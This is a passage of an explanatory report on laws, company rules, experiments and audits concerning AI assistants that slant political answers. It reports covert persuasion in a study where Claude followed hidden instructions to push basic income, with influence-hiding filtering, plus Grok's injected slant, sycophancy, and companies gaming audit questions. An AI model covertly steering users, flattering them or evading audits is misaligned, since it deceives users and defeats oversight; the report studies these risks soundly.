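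The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights includes freedom to hold opinions, so OpenAI should have to consider how ChatGPT might interfere with that freedom. This duty applies even if no particular user is found to have suffered significant harm. But the law leaves the first assessment to the company and does not specify how much slant is acceptable.

The designation may also not cover all of ChatGPT. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) explains that it is based on the search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU. ChatGPT often answers without searching the web, and the strictest rules might not apply to those answers, such as a reply to a user who asks whether a tax is fair. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that the chat function could count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must also assess.

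Outside researchers may benefit most from the designation. Approved researchers will be able to request data from OpenAI to study systemic risks. They could use this data to study which sources ChatGPT selects and cites on a disputed subject, which is hard to do by asking it questions one at a time. Independent auditors will also check OpenAI's compliance, and the company must publish a searchable record of its advertisements.

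Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform* reports the Commission's view that large AI models could come under the law if a company builds them into a service the Commission has already designated. This would cover Grok as part of the social network X. A standalone assistant with fewer than 45 million monthly users in the EU avoids the strictest duties, however slanted it is.

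**Political advertising.** A separate EU regulation requires political advertisements to carry a label that identifies the sponsor and leads to details such as how much the sponsor paid. Advertisers need people's explicit consent to use their personal data to target them online. If a campaign paid a company to make its assistant favour a congestion charge before a referendum, the assistant's answers would probably count as political advertising and need a label. The regulation is mainly about messages that someone pays for, so it is harder to apply to a slant that the company chose for its own reasons.

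The EU's consumer rules on unfair commercial practices ban misleading and aggressive selling, whether or not it causes significant harm. But they protect decisions about buying things, so they offer little protection to someone forming an opinion about a tax.

Goutbeek (2026) argues that existing EU law is not enough now that OpenAI has introduced advertising in ChatGPT. Goutbeek says that advertising creates the same incentives that made social media worse, but that users and regulators will find the resulting risks much harder to detect. Goutbeek wants the EU to address these risks in its planned Digital Fairness Act, which in April 2026 looked likely to appear later that year.

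### The Council of Europe

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, has written more directly about opinions. In 2019 its Committee of Ministers, which represents the member governments, issued a non-binding declaration on the manipulative capabilities of algorithms. The committee warned that personalised and subconscious persuasion could affect people's "cognitive autonomy" and their right to form opinions. It did not define the line between permissible persuasion and unacceptable manipulation, but encouraged governments to start public debates about where to draw it.

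The Council of Europe's December 2025 guidance note on generative AI doesn't define where persuasion becomes manipulation either. It recommends that governments set up independent observatories with permanent facilities for testing AI systems and publish the findings. It also recommends that companies and governments assess the risks to freedom of expression throughout a system's life, with particular attention to children, older people and others in vulnerable situations. Extra assessments are recommended during election periods.

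The note also proposes that regulators be able to suspend a product until the company corrects it, and that users be able to get a meaningful explanation of how a system works and take their conversation history to a competitor. The last proposal would make it easier to leave a slanted assistant that has stored years of memories. The Council of Europe also recommends checking in advance whether a safeguard would itself restrict expression too much. The Council's Steering Committee on Media and Information Society adopted the note only as advice, so users cannot rely on it in court.

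The Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law is a treaty that will bind the states that ratify it once it takes effect. It opened for signature in September 2024, but by the end of 2025 it did not have the five ratifications it needs, at least three of which must come from Council members. The convention requires states to take measures to protect people's ability to form opinions freely, as part of protecting democratic processes. This requirement comes closer to protecting the right to hold opinions than anything in Article 5 of the AI Act. But states may choose how to deal with private companies, and the convention does not specify which kinds of influence states must stop.

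### The United States

The US First Amendment makes it difficult to regulate slanted answers directly. The government generally may not restrict speech because of the view it expresses, and the Supreme Court has held that many false statements are protected too. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about social media, the Court said that a state may not interfere with private speech to impose its own idea of ideological balance. A law requiring assistants to be politically neutral would probably face the same objection.

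Whether an assistant's answers count as anyone's speech would affect how the law treats them. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to decide, at an early stage of a case about a teenager's suicide, that a Character.AI chatbot's output was protected speech. The case was not about political opinions, so it gives only limited guidance.

Under US consumer protection law, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can also act against unfair or deceptive business practices. If a company advertised its assistant as politically neutral while secretly instructing it to favour one side, the FTC could argue that the company had deceived its customers. It would need to show that the claim was likely to affect customers' choices, such as whether to use the assistant, but not that the assistant's politics were wrong. The argument would be much weaker if the company had never promised neutrality.

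State chatbot laws mainly deal with users' safety and with telling them that they are talking to a machine. Since January 2026, California has required companies that offer companion chatbots to disclose that the chatbot is AI if a reasonable person might think it was human. The companies must also have procedures for responding to users who talk about suicide. New York has similar requirements and makes companies repeat the disclosure during long conversations. These laws would not stop a chatbot from slanting what it says about politics.

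Since 2019, California law has banned people from using a bot to influence someone's vote if they intend to mislead that person about whether it is a bot. Users of ChatGPT or Claude know they are talking to a machine, so a company could slant the chatbots' answers without breaking this law.

The US executive order of July 2025 on "woke" AI deals more directly with secret slant, though only in models that federal agencies buy. It requires these models to be "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. Developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can easily find out about them. In principle, this would rule out a secret instruction to favour a congestion charge but allow the same instruction if the company disclosed it.

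That distinction is sensible because it lets people use an openly partisan assistant. But the order also singles out diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology that distorts AI, and names no comparable example from the political right. This shows the risk of letting a government define neutrality, even when the rule itself is reasonable.

### China

China much more directly regulates the opinions that assistants express. Its rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require public-facing services to uphold "core socialist values" and ban content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system. They also require companies to respect users' rights and avoid discrimination.

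Since March 2022, China has also required companies that use recommendation algorithms, a category that includes some systems for generating content, to consider older people's needs when they travel, see a doctor, shop or deal with officials. The companies must also watch for online fraud, but the rules do not mention older people's opinions.

In December 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, published draft rules for AI services that imitate human personalities and form emotional bonds with users. The draft banned emotional manipulation and using misleading information to lead users into unreasonable decisions. It also required companies to encourage older users to name an emergency contact, and banned services that imitate an older user's relatives. Some of these rules might help someone like Thongbue Wongbandue, whose family could not talk him out of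 his trip to New York.

Like the EU ban, the draft addressed manipulation of users' decisions. An assistant that quietly changed a user's view of a government policy might not lead to any unreasonable decision, and if the user came to view the policy more favourably, the regulator would have little reason to object. The 2023 rules give companies a strong incentive to slant answers in favour of government policy.

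## Design rules and safeguards, and how well they work

Most laws don't restrict slanted answers, so users depend largely on the rules that companies write for their own assistants. Several companies publish these rules, but outsiders can check only some of the promises in them. In studies, short warnings protected users fairly well against open argument but failed against biased autocomplete.

### What companies promise

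OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets out how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI says it will not allow anyone to use them for targeted or large-scale manipulation, or to undermine people's autonomy. For ChatGPT, the company further commits in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) never to use system messages (OpenAI's own standing instructions to the model) to compromise objectivity on purpose. It also says it aims to make answers benefit the user rather than increase revenue or keep people chatting for no good reason.

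These promises are weaker when another company builds a product on OpenAI's models. OpenAI treats truthfulness and objectivity as defaults, which either the user or that company can override with an explicit instruction. A user can therefore ask for a one-sided case for rent control, but a property company could also instruct its housing assistant to argue against rent control, and tenants would normally not see the instruction. OpenAI encourages but does not require such companies to keep the promises it makes for ChatGPT. It points out that people can always use ChatGPT instead, but this only helps tenants who suspect a slant. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, lists a further rule against facilitating the "targeted manipulation of political views", but it is unclear whether giving every tenant the same slanted advice would count as targeted.

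Anthropic's rules deal more directly with framing. *Claude's Constitution*, by Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, says that Claude should never try to create a false impression, even through "technically true statements, deceptive framing, selective emphasis". Claude may change people's minds with evidence, sound arguments, and appeals to emotion that are accurate and relevant. The document also suggests that it is a warning sign of manipulation if Claude would be uncomfortable telling someone how it is trying to influence them, or expects that they would be upset to find out. Following a secret instruction to promote a congestion charge would fail this test. The test is much less useful when neither the model nor anyone else has noticed that its answers favor one side.

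Askell and colleagues want Claude, by default, to give balanced information on political questions and not volunteer opinions. Companies that build on Claude may change this default, so one could offer an openly partisan assistant. It is less clear whether a company may offer a secretly partisan assistant that says only true things, because Claude is also supposed to have no hidden agendas.

The rule against hidden agendas did not stop the basic income experiment. Velez and colleagues chose DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5 for it partly because these models were good at finding opportunities to bring up basic income. Claude therefore seems, at least some of the time, to have followed secret instructions to argue against users' opinions.

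In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, which sets thresholds at which a model's capabilities would call for extra safeguards. A model meets the manipulation threshold if someone could misuse it to substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm. A slight slant in Gemini's summaries would fall far below that threshold.

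xAI began publishing Grok's system prompts after the "white genocide" episode of May 2025. When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it said that it wanted the model to explain both sides of a contentious issue without favouring either, and to refuse fewer political questions.

Companies make these promises under political pressure. Fortune (2025) reports that Anthropic publicised its work on political neutrality as the Trump administration stepped up its campaign against "woke AI". A company could just as easily revise its rules to suit the next government. Integrity Institute's *Claude's AI Constitution Series* objects that Anthropic gives Claude the discretion of a trusted professional without a licence that anyone can revoke or a body that bears the consequences of bad decisions.

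### How companies test their own rules

*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes tests that OpenAI uses to measure how well its models follow the *Model Spec*. The tests cover as many of the rules as possible, with a few examples of each. OpenAI reports that newer models comply better, but acknowledges that the comparison is slightly unfair to older models because they are judged by rules written later.

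OpenAI also admits that its models do not yet follow all the rules. Training can lag behind changes to the *Model Spec*, accidentally teach the wrong behaviour, or fail to prepare a model for unusual situations. The document covers only the model, not other ChatGPT features such as memory, so a model could pass every test and still give a user slanted answers because of what the product has stored about them.

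Anthropic trains Claude partly by rewarding answers that fit certain traits, one of which is that nobody should be able to tell from its answers whether Claude is liberal or conservative. The company checks this with its test of paired political requests, which it has published so that others can repeat it.

The results of such tests depend heavily on who chooses the questions. Meta said that Llama 4 refused fewer than 2% of questions on debated political and social topics. In Anthropic's test, a version of Llama 4 refused 9%, the highest rate of the six models. Both figures could be correct, since the questions were different, but either one alone would give a reader a poor idea of how the model behaves.

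Outsiders could also test for conflicts of interest. The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* raises the question of how Claude's expected loyalty to Anthropic will affect its answers to researchers critically examining the company, or to users comparing Claude with its competitors. Anyone can ask several assistants for the same comparison and see whether each one favours its maker. Finding out why is much harder, because outsiders cannot see most of the data and ratings that a company uses in post-training.

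### Three kinds of fair answer

A tenant might ask an assistant whether their city should introduce rent control, a legal limit on rent increases. The assistant could decline to take sides, present each side as its supporters would, or follow the evidence, all of which are arguably fair.

An assistant that declines to take sides might tell a tenant what rent control is, say that people disagree about it, and stop there. This keeps a company with a billion users from spreading its own view, but the tenant learns very little and may turn to a less careful source. The assistant also has to decide which questions are disputed enough to stay neutral on, and that decision can itself be slanted. Askell and colleagues reject the worst version of this approach, giving deliberately vague answers to avoid controversy, as "epistemic cowardice".

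To present each side, the assistant would make the best case for both. Supporters could say that rent control lets families stay near their jobs and schools, and opponents could say that it discourages building and favours people who already have a flat. Anthropic wants Claude to be able to describe each side's views in a way that side would recognise and support, which is called passing the Ideological Turing Test. The tenant gets real arguments, but may wrongly conclude that the evidence is evenly balanced. Someone also has to choose which sides to present, and a debate between tenants and landlords could leave out people still looking for a home or those who would prefer the city to build public housing.

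To follow the evidence, the assistant would report research findings. In a 2019 study of San Francisco, Rebecca Diamond and colleagues found that rent control helped tenants stay in their homes, but affected landlords reduced the supply of rental housing by 15%. DiGiuseppe and Robison classify the belief that rent control improves the amount and quality of affordable housing as a misconception, because it contradicts the consensus among academic economists.

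This is probably the most useful answer for the tenant. However, no study can establish whether security for present tenants is worth having fewer homes for future ones. An assistant that concluded from the 15% that the city should not do it would be presenting a value judgement as a finding. Experts can also be wrong. Any slant in the assistant's description of the evidence may be especially persuasive, since people seem to respond most to factual claims.

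Anthropic's rules combine the three approaches. Claude should always be accurate, present several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus, and not volunteer opinions. It could report the effect on housing supply as a finding, give both sides' views on whether the trade-off is worthwhile, and leave the decision to the tenant. This seems better than any one approach alone, but it makes answers longer and requires Claude to judge where consensus ends.

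Some of the rules conflict. One trait Anthropic has used in training is that Claude should present objective data without suggesting that a person needs to change their mindset. Under Claude's constitution (Askell et al.), Claude should point out things people might not want to hear. If a tenant is certain that rent control increases the supply of housing, an assistant following the trait might just list some studies, while one following the constitution would probably say that the belief looks wrong.

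### Warnings about open argument

In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) tested a short paragraph warning that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, can be prompted to persuade or manipulate, and may emphasise one side of an issue. Participants then had at least three exchanges with an AI that tried to change their opinion, usually by arguing against it.

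In the first experiment, 1,992 Americans discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1. The researchers measured their views with four questions and a choice between two charities, one opposing gentrification and the other promoting zoning reform. On a scale from 0 to 100, people who had read the warning moved 1.8 points less towards the AI's position than those who had not.

In the second experiment, 1,216 people discussed one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5. The general warning reduced the change in opinion by 3.2 points, although the 95% confidence interval just includes zero. A third group also learned which position the AI had been told to argue for, and the reduction was 3.5 points. The difference between the two warnings could easily be due to chance, so there is no clear evidence that revealing the AI's position helped further.

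Combining both experiments, Orchinik and Rand estimate that warnings reduced persuasion by 48% (95% confidence interval 37% to 59%), or only 2.1 points. The percentage looks larger partly because opinions on some issues moved little even without a warning, so a small reduction in points could be a large share of the total.

The effect is still useful for a warning that takes less than a minute to read. But the researchers measured opinions straight after the conversation, when people had only just read the warning. If an assistant showed the same warning every day, many users would probably stop reading it, as they do with cookie notices.

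The wording of a warning seems to matter a great deal. DiGiuseppe and Robison divided participants into four groups before ChatGPT tried to correct an economic misconception they held. One group saw no message. Another read that AI systems may be biased despite their designers' efforts, and that people should treat them as "helpful tools rather than definitive sources of truth". A third read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the political side they opposed. The fourth read the same message as the third, plus facts about the political donations and statements of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. They also saw a photograph of Altman with a politician from the party they opposed, either Donald Trump or Nancy Pelosi.

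| Message | Fall in agreement with the misconception (scale of 0 to 4) | Reduction in persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.20 | – |
| General notice about bias | About the same as with no message | None detectable |
| Bias against the reader's side | 0.93 | 23% |
| The same, with details about Altman | 0.86 | 28% |

The general notice had no detectable effect, whereas Orchinik and Rand's general warning roughly halved persuasion. One possible reason is that the notice described bias as an accident that developers try to correct, while the warning said the AI might be trying to persuade or manipulate. Orchinik and Rand based their warning on the theory that people resist persuasion when they recognise that someone is trying to persuade them. The topics also differed, and people may react differently when an AI corrects a factual belief than when it argues about a political opinion.

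The same theory could explain why labels do so little to reduce persuasion, since knowing that an AI wrote something does not tell a reader what its maker wants. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, showed 1,601 Americans messages about public policies. The messages shifted people's views by almost 10 points, according to Hedrih (2026). It made no difference whether a label attributed them to an AI or a human expert, even though most people believed the labels.

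Warnings can also make people resist the truth. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, 34% of people who saw no warning completely abandoned their misconception, compared with 22% of those who read the strongest warning. That warning also slightly reduced general trust in AI chatbots and made people less willing to use AI to challenge their own opinions. Orchinik and Rand's warning had no significant effect on trust in AI, perhaps because it did not accuse a particular company of favouring a particular party. Orchinik and Rand did not test whether their warning would make people reject accurate corrections.

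Limits on the model itself may better separate true claims from false ones. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026) reports that telling models to give only accurate information made them much less able to promote conspiracy beliefs.

### Why warnings may fail with autocomplete

Warnings made no difference in the autocomplete experiment, most likely because a warning helps people argue back, and autocomplete gives them nobody to argue with. In a conversation, the AI's claims are clearly separate from the user's own thoughts. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's transcripts, people who had read the strongest message wrote more and argued more, and there was little sign that they simply dismissed what ChatGPT said.

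Someone writing an essay is concentrating on the next sentence. To correct for the AI's influence, they would have to know which of their ideas came from its suggestions. Even people who accepted none of the suggested words shifted towards the AI's position. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) found that warning people about an AI's mistakes did make them less likely to adopt its bias when it advised them on decisions. That fits the same explanation, because advice on a decision is easier to recognise as someone else's than an idea that comes up while writing.

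This explanation is still uncertain because the experiments used different warnings and topics, and none tested the same warning against both kinds of influence. A fairer comparison would randomly assign people to a conversation or to autocomplete, and give both groups the same warning and arguments.

A warning about persuasion might also do little to protect users from sycophancy. An assistant that agrees with its user does not seem to be persuading anyone, so the user has no reason to resist. It might be more useful to warn users that the assistant would probably have agreed with the opposite opinion too.

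### Audits, published prompts and a choice of assistants

Some safeguards do not rely on each user being alert. Outside auditors could regularly ask assistants the same questions and look for changes in the answers, companies could publish their system prompts, and users could compare several assistants. The table lists judgements of what each safeguard is likely to catch, since no trial has directly compared them.

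| Influence | Repeated audits | Published system prompts | Comparing assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented facts in an open argument | Yes, if auditors check the facts | Only if the prompt orders them | Often |
| Unintended lean in summaries | If it changes, or auditors agree on a benchmark | No | Only if the others lean differently |
| Secret instruction from the assistant's maker | Yes, if it affects the test questions | Yes, if the published prompt is complete | Usually |
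| Secret instruction from a company using another's model | Only if auditors test that product | Only if that company publishes its prompt | Usually |
| Biased autocomplete | Only if auditors test writing tools | Only if the prompt causes it | Unlikely |
| Agreement with the user | Only if test questions express opinions | Only if the prompt encourages it | Unlikely |
| Slant based on a user's stored memories | Only if test accounts have a history | No | Perhaps |

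An audit has to repeat each question many times, because an assistant's answers to the same question vary. Suppose an auditor asks about rent control 200 times a week, and the share of answers that mention the loss of rental homes falls from 60% to 45%. The standard error, which measures how much this difference would typically vary by chance, is √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 200 + 0.45 × 0.55 ÷ 200), or about 5 percentage points. The fall is three times as large, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. With only 20 answers a week, the standard error would be about 16 points, and the auditor could not tell whether the assistant's behavior had changed.

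Auditors who follow many topics also need to guard against false alarms. With 150 topics, about seven would change by more than two standard errors in a typical week even if the company had altered nothing. A change does not prove bad intent either, because the assistant may have retrieved a new study or the company may have corrected an earlier slant.

Repeated audits are best at catching sudden changes, such as the one that made Grok bring up South Africa. They are much worse at catching a slant that was there from the start, because the auditor then needs a neutral answer to compare it with. Audits also need to test the product people use, including its system prompt. Anthropic's test left out the system prompts for GPT-5 and Gemini. It also covered only single answers, but a slant or a habit of agreeing with the user may appear only later in a conversation. A dishonest company could recognise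 well-known test questions and answer them with special care, so auditors have good reason to keep some questions secret.

Publishing system prompts lets outsiders read instructions before anyone has measured their effects. For example, anyone could read the July 2025 instruction that allowed Grok to make "politically incorrect" claims. But xAI blamed the antisemitic posts that followed on outdated instructions in another part of its code, so the published prompt may not have contained everything that shaped the answers. In the same month, users saw from the searches Grok 4 displayed that it sometimes looked up Elon Musk's posts before answering questions on subjects such as Israel and the Palestinians, although its system prompt did not seem to tell it to. Showing users an assistant's searches may therefore reveal some slants that its published prompt would not.

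DeepSeek and Anthropic could have published every instruction they use in their own apps without revealing the covert assistant's instructions in the basic income experiment, because Velez and colleagues added those on their own platform. The platform also used a second model to judge whether each remark about basic income sounded natural. If a remark in the last paragraph of an answer seemed forced, the platform deleted that paragraph before the user saw it. A company could hide its influence in the same way without necessarily mentioning this step in its main system prompt.

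A user who suspects a slant can ask another company's assistant the same question. If three assistants each independently left out an important fact in 20% of their answers, all three would omit it less than 1% of the time (0.2³ = 0.008). But assistants are trained on much of the same text and may search the same web pages, so their omissions are not independent. Comparing answers works best against a slant that one company added on purpose. It is much less helpful with sycophancy, because a user who describes a quarrel from one side may get sympathetic answers from all three. Some people would also just use the assistant whose answers fit their politics.

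Ghosh and colleagues propose that a single assistant should show several "personas" side by side, each with a different perspective or expertise, so that users have to compare answers. This would spare users from asking every question several times, which most people will not do. A tenant asking about rent control might see replies from an economist, a tenants' organiser and a builder. The proposal still needs testing with users, who may just read the reply they expect to like. The personas would also typically run on the same model, so the same factual error could appear in every reply, and the company would still decide which personas to include.
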